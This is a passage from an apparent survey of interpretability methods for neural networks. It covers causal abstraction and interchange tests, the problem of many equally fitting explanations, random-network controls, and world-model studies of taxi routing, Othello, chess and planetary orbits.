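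For the walker, suppose the base input is RRRR, which ends on square 5, and the source input is one R followed by three stays, which ends on square 2. We copy the activations that supposedly carry the square from the source run into the base run. In the simple model, this changes the square from 5 to 2, so R should become legal. If the network still rules out R, then either those activations don't carry the square or the later layers don't use them to compute which moves are legal.

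A successful swap is weak evidence if we copy too much. If we copy all of a layer's activations, the later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the source, so any network that gives the right answer for the source passes. If we test only whether R is legal, even the network that just checks for four Rs in a row would pass on every pair of four-move walks.

The test is more demanding when the output depends on two variables and we swap only one. Geiger and colleagues use a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer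 is again "false". If we copy the result for the first pair from the source into the base, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching, and the answer should be "true". A network cannot get this right by repeating its answer to either input. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm, and it passed every swap of this kind.

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. *Distributed alignment search* therefore looks for directions in the activations. It rotates a layer's activations, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the swaps have the effects the simple model predicts. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Wu and colleagues scaled this search up to large language models in 2023. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026)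 uses the method to study how the language model Llama does arithmetic.

The researcher picks a simple model in advance, then searches the network for a place where it fits. A good fit is more convincing if few other models would have fitted equally well.

### Several descriptions that pass

A network that passes every test for "the walker's current square" will also pass every test for "distance from the right wall". That distance is 5 minus the square, so a swap that changes the square from 5 to 2 changes the distance from 0 to 3, and both descriptions predict that R becomes legal. Geiger and colleagues call this relationship a *bijective translation*. Having two equivalent descriptions is a problem only if someone claims that the network counts from the left.

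A coarser description with only three values, "left wall", "middle" and "right wall", also passes if we check only which moves are legal next. It may even explain that output better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. If we say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, if we say that R is legal because the walker is on square 3, we wrongly suggest that R would be illegal on every other square.

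The coarse description fails once the walk continues, because a walker in the middle that moves right reaches the wall from square 4 but not from square 2 or 3. Swapping the state partway through a walk and then running the remaining moves could therefore show which description fits the network better.

Some descriptions that pass the same test conflict more seriously. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in this network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical functions that fit their activations, and found an average of 536 sets of labels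 that worked per circuit.

A neuron can fit two labels. If it adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and then looking for them in the network. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

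Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

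These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the same algorithm found in two places counts as two incompatible explanations, even though the network may contain two copies of it, like the redundant weights that ablation could not detect. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few cases where two explanations could differ. A language model has far more inputs that could help distinguish between explanations, but there are also far more possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

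It is unclear whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept either of two explanations that always agree. But explanations that agree on every swap tested so far may disagree on the next one. Simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between them, because it did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

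### When the map does the work

An *alignment map* turns a layer's activations into the coordinates that the researcher swaps, and its inverse turns them back. Distributed alignment search uses only rotations for this map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that, and networks may encode some quantities nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves the task.

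The proof needs four assumptions, which the paper describes as reasonable for real networks. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for every output there must be some setting of each layer's activations that produces it. The network must also be large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

The walker shows why the result holds. Because the activations identify the whole walk, the map can compute the square and store it in one coordinate. After we swap that coordinate, the inverse map can output activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The network then passes the test even though the map did all the tracking. The same method works for any other algorithm that gives the correct legal moves.

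Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned. They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs of shapes and compared rotations with flexible nonlinear maps. With rotations, accuracy for the two algorithms that check whether pairs match dropped substantially at the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network makes these comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

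They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Their algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, and Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they cannot justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task.

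In another experiment, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used different names from those it was trained on. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

### Making the test harder to pass

The simplest remedy is to limit the map. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps, which also let researchers compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. An edit much larger than those changes may force the network into a state it would never reach on its own. But any limit on the map is also an assumption about how the network encodes information. A researcher who used linear maps to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT could easily conclude that it did not represent the board. Geiger and colleagues prefer a theory that allows all maps and treats each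 choice of map as a hypothesis to test.

Researchers can also fit the map on some swaps and test it on others that differ in a relevant way, such as sentences with new names. For the walker, we could fit the map on short walks and test it on long ones, where a map that had only memorised walks would fail.

Swaps are also more informative when rival accounts predict different outputs for them. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) studies networks whose modules send each other messages. In its main example, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When someone asks where the football is, the first module might send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it might send the answer itself for the second to repeat. Under both accounts, the network answers correctly with the messages and fails without them.

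He and Wu separate these possibilities by copying the first module's message from a source input into a base input. In the base input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the source input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module doesn't use the copied message, the answer will be "room". If it repeats an answer contained in the message, the answer will be "kitchen". If it looks up Bill's location in its own memory, the answer will be "hospital".

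The swap correctly identified the mechanism in all 4,096 trials on small networks that He and Wu had built to work in one way or the other. In their four main models, 97% of swaps produced the answer that requires a lookup, compared with 0.4% of runs without a swap. Two other models differed only in their training data. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch gave the same results for both, but the swap showed that one repeated answers and the other looked them up. These networks were unusually easy to test because most had only one channel between modules. He and Wu also applied the method to a pretrained transformer, but at a point where they already knew what information passed through.

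Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they are measuring, which interventions they allow, and which explanations those interventions cannot tell apart. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A careful claim about the walker might be that copying certain activations between walks of up to 100 moves changes the legal next moves in the way expected from the current square. Readers could then see that the evidence does not rule out the three-value description, because nobody continued the walks after copying the activations.

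### Plausible results from random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They collect published cases in which input attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction all gave plausible results on networks with random weights. They also ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better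 than chance.

Some of these results are correct. A random network passes on a lot of information about the words it receives, so a probe can correctly find traces of sentiment there, and exact Shapley values for a random network are correct for that network. The mistake is to conclude that these results reflect something the network learned in training. The problem is worse when a nonlinear alignment map is applied to an untrained language model, because the map matches the network to an algorithm that the network cannot carry out.

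The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate with uncertainty. A researcher should first specify which questions the explanation must answer, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. If two explanations do equally well, the data give no reason to prefer one, and the researcher should report that uncertainty rather than choose.

As a minimum check, they suggest applying the same method to $B$ networks with random weights. Let $T$ measure how well the explanation fits, for example a probe's accuracy, or how well attribution scores predict the effects of interventions. The p-value is

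$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must therefore beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

With this check, many apparently strong results disappeared. At every layer of the trained BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. On Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe for the coordinates of places passed clearly in the final layers. Its random controls kept the trained token embeddings, so this result suggests that the later layers add geographical information to what the embeddings carry.

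BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test that allows no ties among 20 controls can easily miss a real difference. Passing the test is also weak evidence, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. A trained XOR network could beat every random control and still have thousands of conflicting explanations.

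### Whether an edit lasts

Most interchange tests check only the next output. But if a network carries a state forward, changing that state should also change later outputs to match. Suppose we change the walker's square from 5 to 2 and the network allows R. If the network then recomputes the position from the original moves, it may put the walker back on square 5 at the next step.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long edits last in world models that simulate a game or a physical system by predicting the next image from the previous images and an action. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. They used three simulators with different designs and three tasks: two video games and a pole balanced on a cart.

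Their main edit replaces some of the simulator's activations with those computed from the real image. They then run the simulator for eight more steps without further edits and compare its predictions with those of an unedited run that has the same actions and random noise. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the edit raised accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so about a third of the original gain remained.

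Averaged over the eight later steps, the edit improved predictions in all nine combinations of simulator and task, but the benefit shrank in five of them as the simulation went on. Sometimes it grew, as with a simulator called DIAMOND, where the edit improved predictions of the cart and pole by 6.0 percentage points at first and by an average of 9.0 points afterwards.

To find out what carried the effect forward, Yao and colleagues restored individual parts of the simulator's state to their unedited values and measured how much of the gain disappeared. The newest generated image carried the effect in DIAMOND, the network's recurrent memory carried it in DreamerV3, and both carried it in STORM. An edit to DIAMOND can therefore last because it changed the image that the simulator receives as its next input, without changing any lasting internal record.

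The main edit also uses activations from the real image, which nobody would have when predicting the future. Yao and colleagues tested ten methods that estimate the correction from what is available at the time. Most of their effects were small, and the best method beat the main edit in only one of the nine combinations. One reason may be that researchers usually train such methods to fix the current prediction. When Yao and colleagues instead trained one method on its effects over the next four steps, the later benefit increased on several tasks, most clearly for DIAMOND with the cart and pole.

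These experiments are better evidence of where a simulator can be corrected than of what it represents. The main edit replaces a whole set of activations, so it does not isolate a variable such as the pole's angle. A stricter test would change only the activations thought to represent the angle and check whether the pole then falls as it should from its new position.

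## What behaviour reveals about a world model, and the reverse

Recent experiments show that a network's outputs can be misleading evidence about whether it has a world model. A network may give directions that nobody with a map would give and still have a map. It may also predict its world almost perfectly without having learned how that world works. The alternative is to experiment on its activations, which takes a lot of work and, for many commercial models, is possible only for the developers.

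### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi trips into lists of directions. Each list began with the origin and destination and continued with moves such as "N" or "SW" until a token marked the end. The streets form a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 segments. The researchers built one training set from the shortest route for each trip, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the length of each street, and a third from random walks through the city. They trained transformers on each set without showing them a map.

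These models did very well by the usual measures. Between new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Their top predictions for the next move were almost always legal, and linear probes correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 91% to 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues based two stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. It implies that for any two distinct states, in a description with no redundant ones, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. For squares 3 and 2 on the walker's row, as we saw, LL does this. Let $B(q_1, q_2)$ be the set of all such sequences, which are legal from $q_1$ and first break the rules from $q_2$ at their last move. The *distinction* test takes two routes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that end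 in these states, and measures how many of the sequences the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\big|B(q_1, q_2) \cap \big(L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2)\big)\big|}{|B(q_1, q_2)|}.$$

Here $L^m(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after $s$, meaning those in which it gives every move a probability above 1%.

The *compression* test compares two routes that end in the same state, such as RRRR and RRLRRR. Any continuation that is acceptable after one route should also be acceptable after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other.

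The random-walk model had a recall of 1.00 on the distinction test but passed the compression test for only half of the states. The model trained on shortest paths had a recall of 0.20 and a compression score of 0.10, and the model trained on noisy shortest paths had a recall of 0.24 and a compression score of 0.05. With continuations of a single move, the random-walk model's compression score was 100%, so a test that looked only one move ahead would have missed its problem.

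To picture what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and drew a map that would fit them. They interpreted the routes generously, using a real street wherever one matched the move and inventing a street only when the model made an illegal move. They then chose the invented street that let the route continue longest. The map for the random-walk model still contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross over others.

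A model with a perfect map might produce an equally strange picture if it occasionally output a wrong turn. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed a turn in 20% of them, the same share as the model's own routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these altered routes looked much more like Manhattan than the map drawn from the model's routes.

The models also coped badly with detours. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 10% of the moves at random, the share of valid routes dropped from 99% to 8% for the shortest-path model. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 74% of its routes valid even when three quarters of its moves were replaced at random. This fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal move the model gave the lowest probability. Vafa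 and colleagues concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the street map.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In their September 2026 study of the random-walk model's activations, Beckmann and colleagues pointed out that a model can produce incoherent routes either because its map is bad or because it loses its place on a good one, and that the routes alone do not show which.

Averaging the model's activations over many visits to each intersection, then subtracting the overall average, gave one direction per intersection. The position edits described earlier used these directions. For 94.0% of intersections, moving the taxi's represented position changed its next move as intended in more than half of the situations tested. The average probability of the intended move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

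A map shows where each street leads as well as which intersections exist. For each of the eight compass moves, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the intersection that the move would reach. At intersections left out of training, the probes predicted the correct destination, out of 4,516 intersections, for 89.2% of legal moves. Probes trained on shuffled answers were correct for 0.03%.

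The model also keeps a running record of its position. On rides of about 30 moves, the researchers could read the current intersection 99.8% of the time. After they erased the record of earlier positions from the activations, this fell to 14.8%. Erasing the directions for the earlier moves had almost no effect. So the model mostly updates a recent position instead of recounting all its moves from the start.

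The model can move legally if it knows the streets and its current position, but to reach its destination it also uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. This is a pair of directions in the activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the model travelled that way for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

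### How the taxi gets lost

The model's illegal moves come from the way it stores the map. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. The directions for that many intersections cannot all be at right angles, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. This arrangement is called *superposition*.

Suppose the true intersection has direction $u_T$ and a wrong one has direction $u_L$, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. If the activations contain the true position with strength $a$ plus some noise $n$, the wrong intersection has the higher score whenever

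$$n \cdot (u_L - u_T) > a\,(1 - c).$$

When $c$ is close to 1, a little noise is enough to make the model confuse the two intersections. This is usually harmless, because intersections with similar directions tend to have the same legal moves, and the record of recent positions then helps the model recover the correct position. But if $a$ becomes small, noise can also make the model mistake the taxi's intersection for one with quite different legal moves. The model then makes a move that would be legal there but is illegal at the taxi's actual position.

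The random pairs of intersections used for the strange map create these conditions. They are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Positions where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go made up 5.4% of this stress test, compared with only 0.1% in rides like those used for training. These positions accounted for 57.4% of the stress test's illegal moves, and the position signal was much weaker in them than usual.

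Altogether, 8.5% of the stress rides contained an illegal move. The model reached its destination on 81% of pairs, so more than half of the unsuccessful rides contained no illegal move. The control with altered routes had ruled out occasional random slips, but it could not rule out that the model sometimes loses track of its position.

In the adversarial detour test, 25.6% of 10,000 rides contained an illegal move. A single forced move did not harm the position signal more than an ordinary move did. But the least likely legal move nearly always leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly leaves the taxi far from the destination late in the ride.

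Failures on the compression test came mainly from long, difficult continuations, not from a failure to recognise that two routes had reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

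They tested this explanation by changing the activations. Clearing the noise just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Weakening the position signal and adding noise in healthy rides caused illegal moves. When they added the true intersection's direction to the activations after every move, the share of stress rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the share of detour rides that succeeded rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most of the detour failures remained.

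### Which models have a map

For the random-walk model only, these results overturn the inference that a distorted map drawn from the model's routes means a distorted map in the network. The behaviour that worried Vafa and colleagues is real, and it matters to passengers even if the network's map is accurate. Their verdict also seems right for the other two models, as the table shows. An intersection counts as readable here if it can be identified correctly from the activations on at least 90% of visits.

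| Training | Readable intersections | Next intersection predicted by a probe | Stress rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

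A linear probe trained directly on the shortest-path model's activations identified the current intersection with 92.3% accuracy, which misleadingly suggested that the model could navigate competently. The detour test showed that it could not. Edits along the probe's directions also changed the next move as intended in only 20.5% of cases, and edits along the averaged directions did so in 35.5%.

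The two small models come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). Teoh and colleagues trained both on six passes through the random walks, whereas Vafa and colleagues had used one, because performance was still improving after the first pass. When three quarters of the moves were replaced at random, 85% of routes from the model with ordinary next-token training were valid, compared with 74% for the original model. *Next-latent prediction*, which also trains the network to predict its own next activations from the present ones and the next token, raised this to 95%, although training the network to predict several tokens ahead did equally well. The map drawn from the next-latent model's routes had only scattered, mostly local errors. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect too little training.

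The small model trained on ordinary next-token prediction shows a problem with ranking models by their maps. Probes read its streets less accurately than the large model's, and position edits worked for fewer intersections, yet it got lost less often. In the stress test, the wrong intersection had the strongest signal after 0.56% of its moves, compared with 1.52% for the large model.

### Predicting planets without gravity

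Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explained tides and falling apples. In the 2025 study that includes the walker, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law of gravity.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. To find out what these predictions were based on, the researchers used an *inductive bias probe*, which trains the model a little further on small new tasks and, despite its name, does not read activations. This further training reveals the model's *inductive bias*, which is its tendency to prefer some generalisations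 over others when the data allow several.

The walker shows how this works. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on 100 labelled walks and ask it to label others. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the label that the model gives to walk $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the square where the walk ends. The two metrics are

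$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same label to walks that end on the same square, and D-IB is high if it gives different labels to walks that end on different squares. A model that labelled every walk 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. Two different squares often receive the same label by chance, so the researchers rescale both metrics so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

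For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers therefore compared the model's generalisations with those of an *oracle*, a simple predictor that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They also trained the transformer further to predict the gravitational force itself,

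$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then ran a *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

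The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer did not generalise by Newton's law, but they are not evidence that it contains five other laws. A search for a formula has to return something, and if the predictions follow no simple law, small differences between samples can decide which formula it returns.

Three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly at a version of this task. They received a planet's positions and ten of the 450 force values and had to fill in the rest. Their training texts contained plenty of physics, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so they first had to recognise where Newton's law applied.

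### Learning new tasks about the walker and Othello

On the five-square row, the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, even though all its predictions were legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and updates a memory of fixed size, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter rows.

To measure how far the networks grouped states by their legal next moves, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 for squares with the same legal moves, such as 2 and 3, and 0.71 for squares with different ones. The gap was larger in Othello, where the scores were 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. Another network, trained further to output the whole board, often got some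 discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

A model that groups states this way can still represent the finer state. The taxi model groups intersections in the same way, yet its activations distinguish nearly all of them. Beckmann and colleagues found that, during training, a small model first grouped intersections by legal moves and only later separated the members of each group. The grouping then persisted and, as we saw, made many mix-ups harmless.

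Another reason for caution about low scores on the inductive bias probe is that a network can score low despite having learned something useful. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while a transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these metrics, the training had either no benefit or a harmful effect. But when the researchers trained both on a realistic new task, judging which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer with earlier Othello training was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so the earlier training had clearly taught the network something about the board. Across the five types of trained network, a combination of the two metrics correlated with accuracy on three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96, but five networks are too few to establish much.

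Whether an Othello model appears to have a world model also depends on the behavioural test. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models, one trained on random games and one on championship games. Both made legal moves when their games were not disturbed. The model trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98, and 97% of its games stayed legal when random legal moves replaced 10% of its own. The figures for the championship model were 0.00 and 5%. So a network trained on random games can track the board almost perfectly for playing legal moves, while a similar network makes poor use of the board when it learns something new from 100 examples.

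### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so at first they contain no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its vector had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that represents distance this poorly will have difficulty representing a force that depends on it.

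Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network continuous coordinates, but small errors built up when it predicted many steps in a row. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training helped the network recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins did.

But these changes did not produce a precise representation of force. With a window of 100 past positions, linear probes predicted the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and the properties of the orbit's ellipse, such as its length and width, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. When Liu and colleagues shortened the window to two positions, the $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. They describe the network with the longer window as Keplerian and the one with the shorter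 window as Newtonian.

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work over short steps. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\vec{a}_t$ the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, then

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec{a}_t.$$

However, the same equation weakens the evidence, because rearranging it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. If the activations contain the two input positions and the network's prediction of the third, a linear probe can read the components of the force from them whether or not the network used a force to make its prediction. The force's magnitude is not a linear function of its components, so a linear probe that reads it accurately is better evidence. Changing the represented force and checking whether the planet's predicted position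 changes accordingly would be better still.

Their setting was also simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun that always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Reading a force out of the network is also a different test from the inductive bias probe. The reply shows that transformers can represent forces under the right conditions, but not that such a transformer would apply Newton's law to a new task.

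The reply actually supports Vafa and colleagues' view that good prediction doesn't show that a network has a particular world model. The network with the long window made the more accurate predictions, and it represented ellipses more precisely than forces. An ellipse is a good model of a single planet's orbit, but it would lead to wrong predictions if a passing star pulled the planet off course. We couldn't detect this weakness from the network's accuracy on ordinary orbits.

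### Playing chess to force an illegal move

Tests on random inputs can miss failures that a determined opponent would find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) calls a model *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, then wrote programs that played White against the models and tried to provoke an illegal reply.

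The most effective program looks one move ahead. After a sequence $s$, it considers each legal move $a$ and finds the illegal reply $b$ to which the model $M$ would give the highest probability. It then plays the move for which this probability is greatest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \text{ legal}} \;\max_{b \text{ illegal}} \; M(b \mid s, a).$$

The program itself never breaks the rules, so every failure happens in a position that a real game could reach.

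The models with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but none of the 24 was sound. The program forced an illegal move in nearly every game against most of them. One model, trained on ten million random games with the usual next-token objective, failed in 97% of games. Some models trained to predict all the legal moves, not just the one played, became extremely unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Game length should not have this effect on a network that relies only on the current board.

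The models that were hardest to defeat were trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. With next-token training, such a model failed in a little under 40% of games that began with an opening from its training data, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had seemed sound because its moves kept leading to familiar positions. Good players use only a small fraction of the legal moves, so a model that imitates them rarely reaches positions unlike those in its training data.

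In the taxi and Othello experiments, models trained on random data learned the rules much better than models trained on purposeful data. The chess results are less clear. Even after random openings, the Lichess model failed less often than the model trained on random games did after familiar openings, but the Lichess model was also trained on more games.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer. One of their programs chose moves that would make the probe's board as wrong as possible, but it was weak at provoking illegal moves. When it provoked one from a model trained on a large dataset, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases. The model's activations therefore usually contained enough information to rule out the illegal move.

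They conclude from this that the board represented in the activations has little causal influence on the moves. However, their probes read only the last layer, where the next move must be ready and the network may no longer use the board. The edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers. An earlier representation of the chessboard might still affect the moves, but the experiment shows that an accurate readout just before the output does not guarantee a legal move.

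### From an internal map to a forecast

Knowing that a network has and uses an accurate map helps predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. The taxi models with a readable map usually coped with heavy detours, while those without one almost never did. The same relationship appeared during training. After 10,000 steps, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read 71% of the intersections in a small model, and it completed 29% of its detour rides. After 45,000 steps, the figures were 98% and 60%.

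Beyond that point, the quality of the map is a poor guide to behaviour. By 300,000 steps, the share of readable intersections had risen by only two more percentage points, while the share of completed detour rides had risen to 77%. The remaining failures depended on how reliably the model found its place on the map, which the map's quality does not measure. In the large model, 99.6% of intersections were readable, yet 8.5% of stress rides contained an illegal move. Nobody could have calculated the second figure from the first, because the first came from rides like those in the model's training data.

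The map is more useful for predicting what a mistake will look like. In one experiment, researchers pushed the model's activations towards a wrong intersection. At the strongest setting, the model's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. If we know where the model has placed the taxi, we can predict which moves it is likely to favour, even when they are illegal at the taxi's real location.

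The researchers needed the behavioural tests before they could predict when the model would make mistakes. Vafa and colleagues had found the kinds of trip on which it failed, and the study of its activations then explained what those trips had in common. That explanation supports new predictions, such as that the model should be reliable on short trips and much less reliable late in a long trip when the destination is still far away, whether or not anyone has forced a detour. But the explanation concerns the position signal, and researchers would have to measure how strong that signal is on other kinds of trip.

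## Attribution through learned internal features

Beckmann and colleagues could search the taxi network for intersections because they had a map of Manhattan. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might represent while it answers a question. Researchers can instead train a second network to find recurring patterns in the model's activations, then work out what the patterns stand for and divide the credit for an output among them. If one pattern stands for Texas, the attribution is also evidence about what the model represents.

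### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers call these patterns *features*, in the mechanistic sense. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because many are active on several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition, which also let the taxi network represent thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions.

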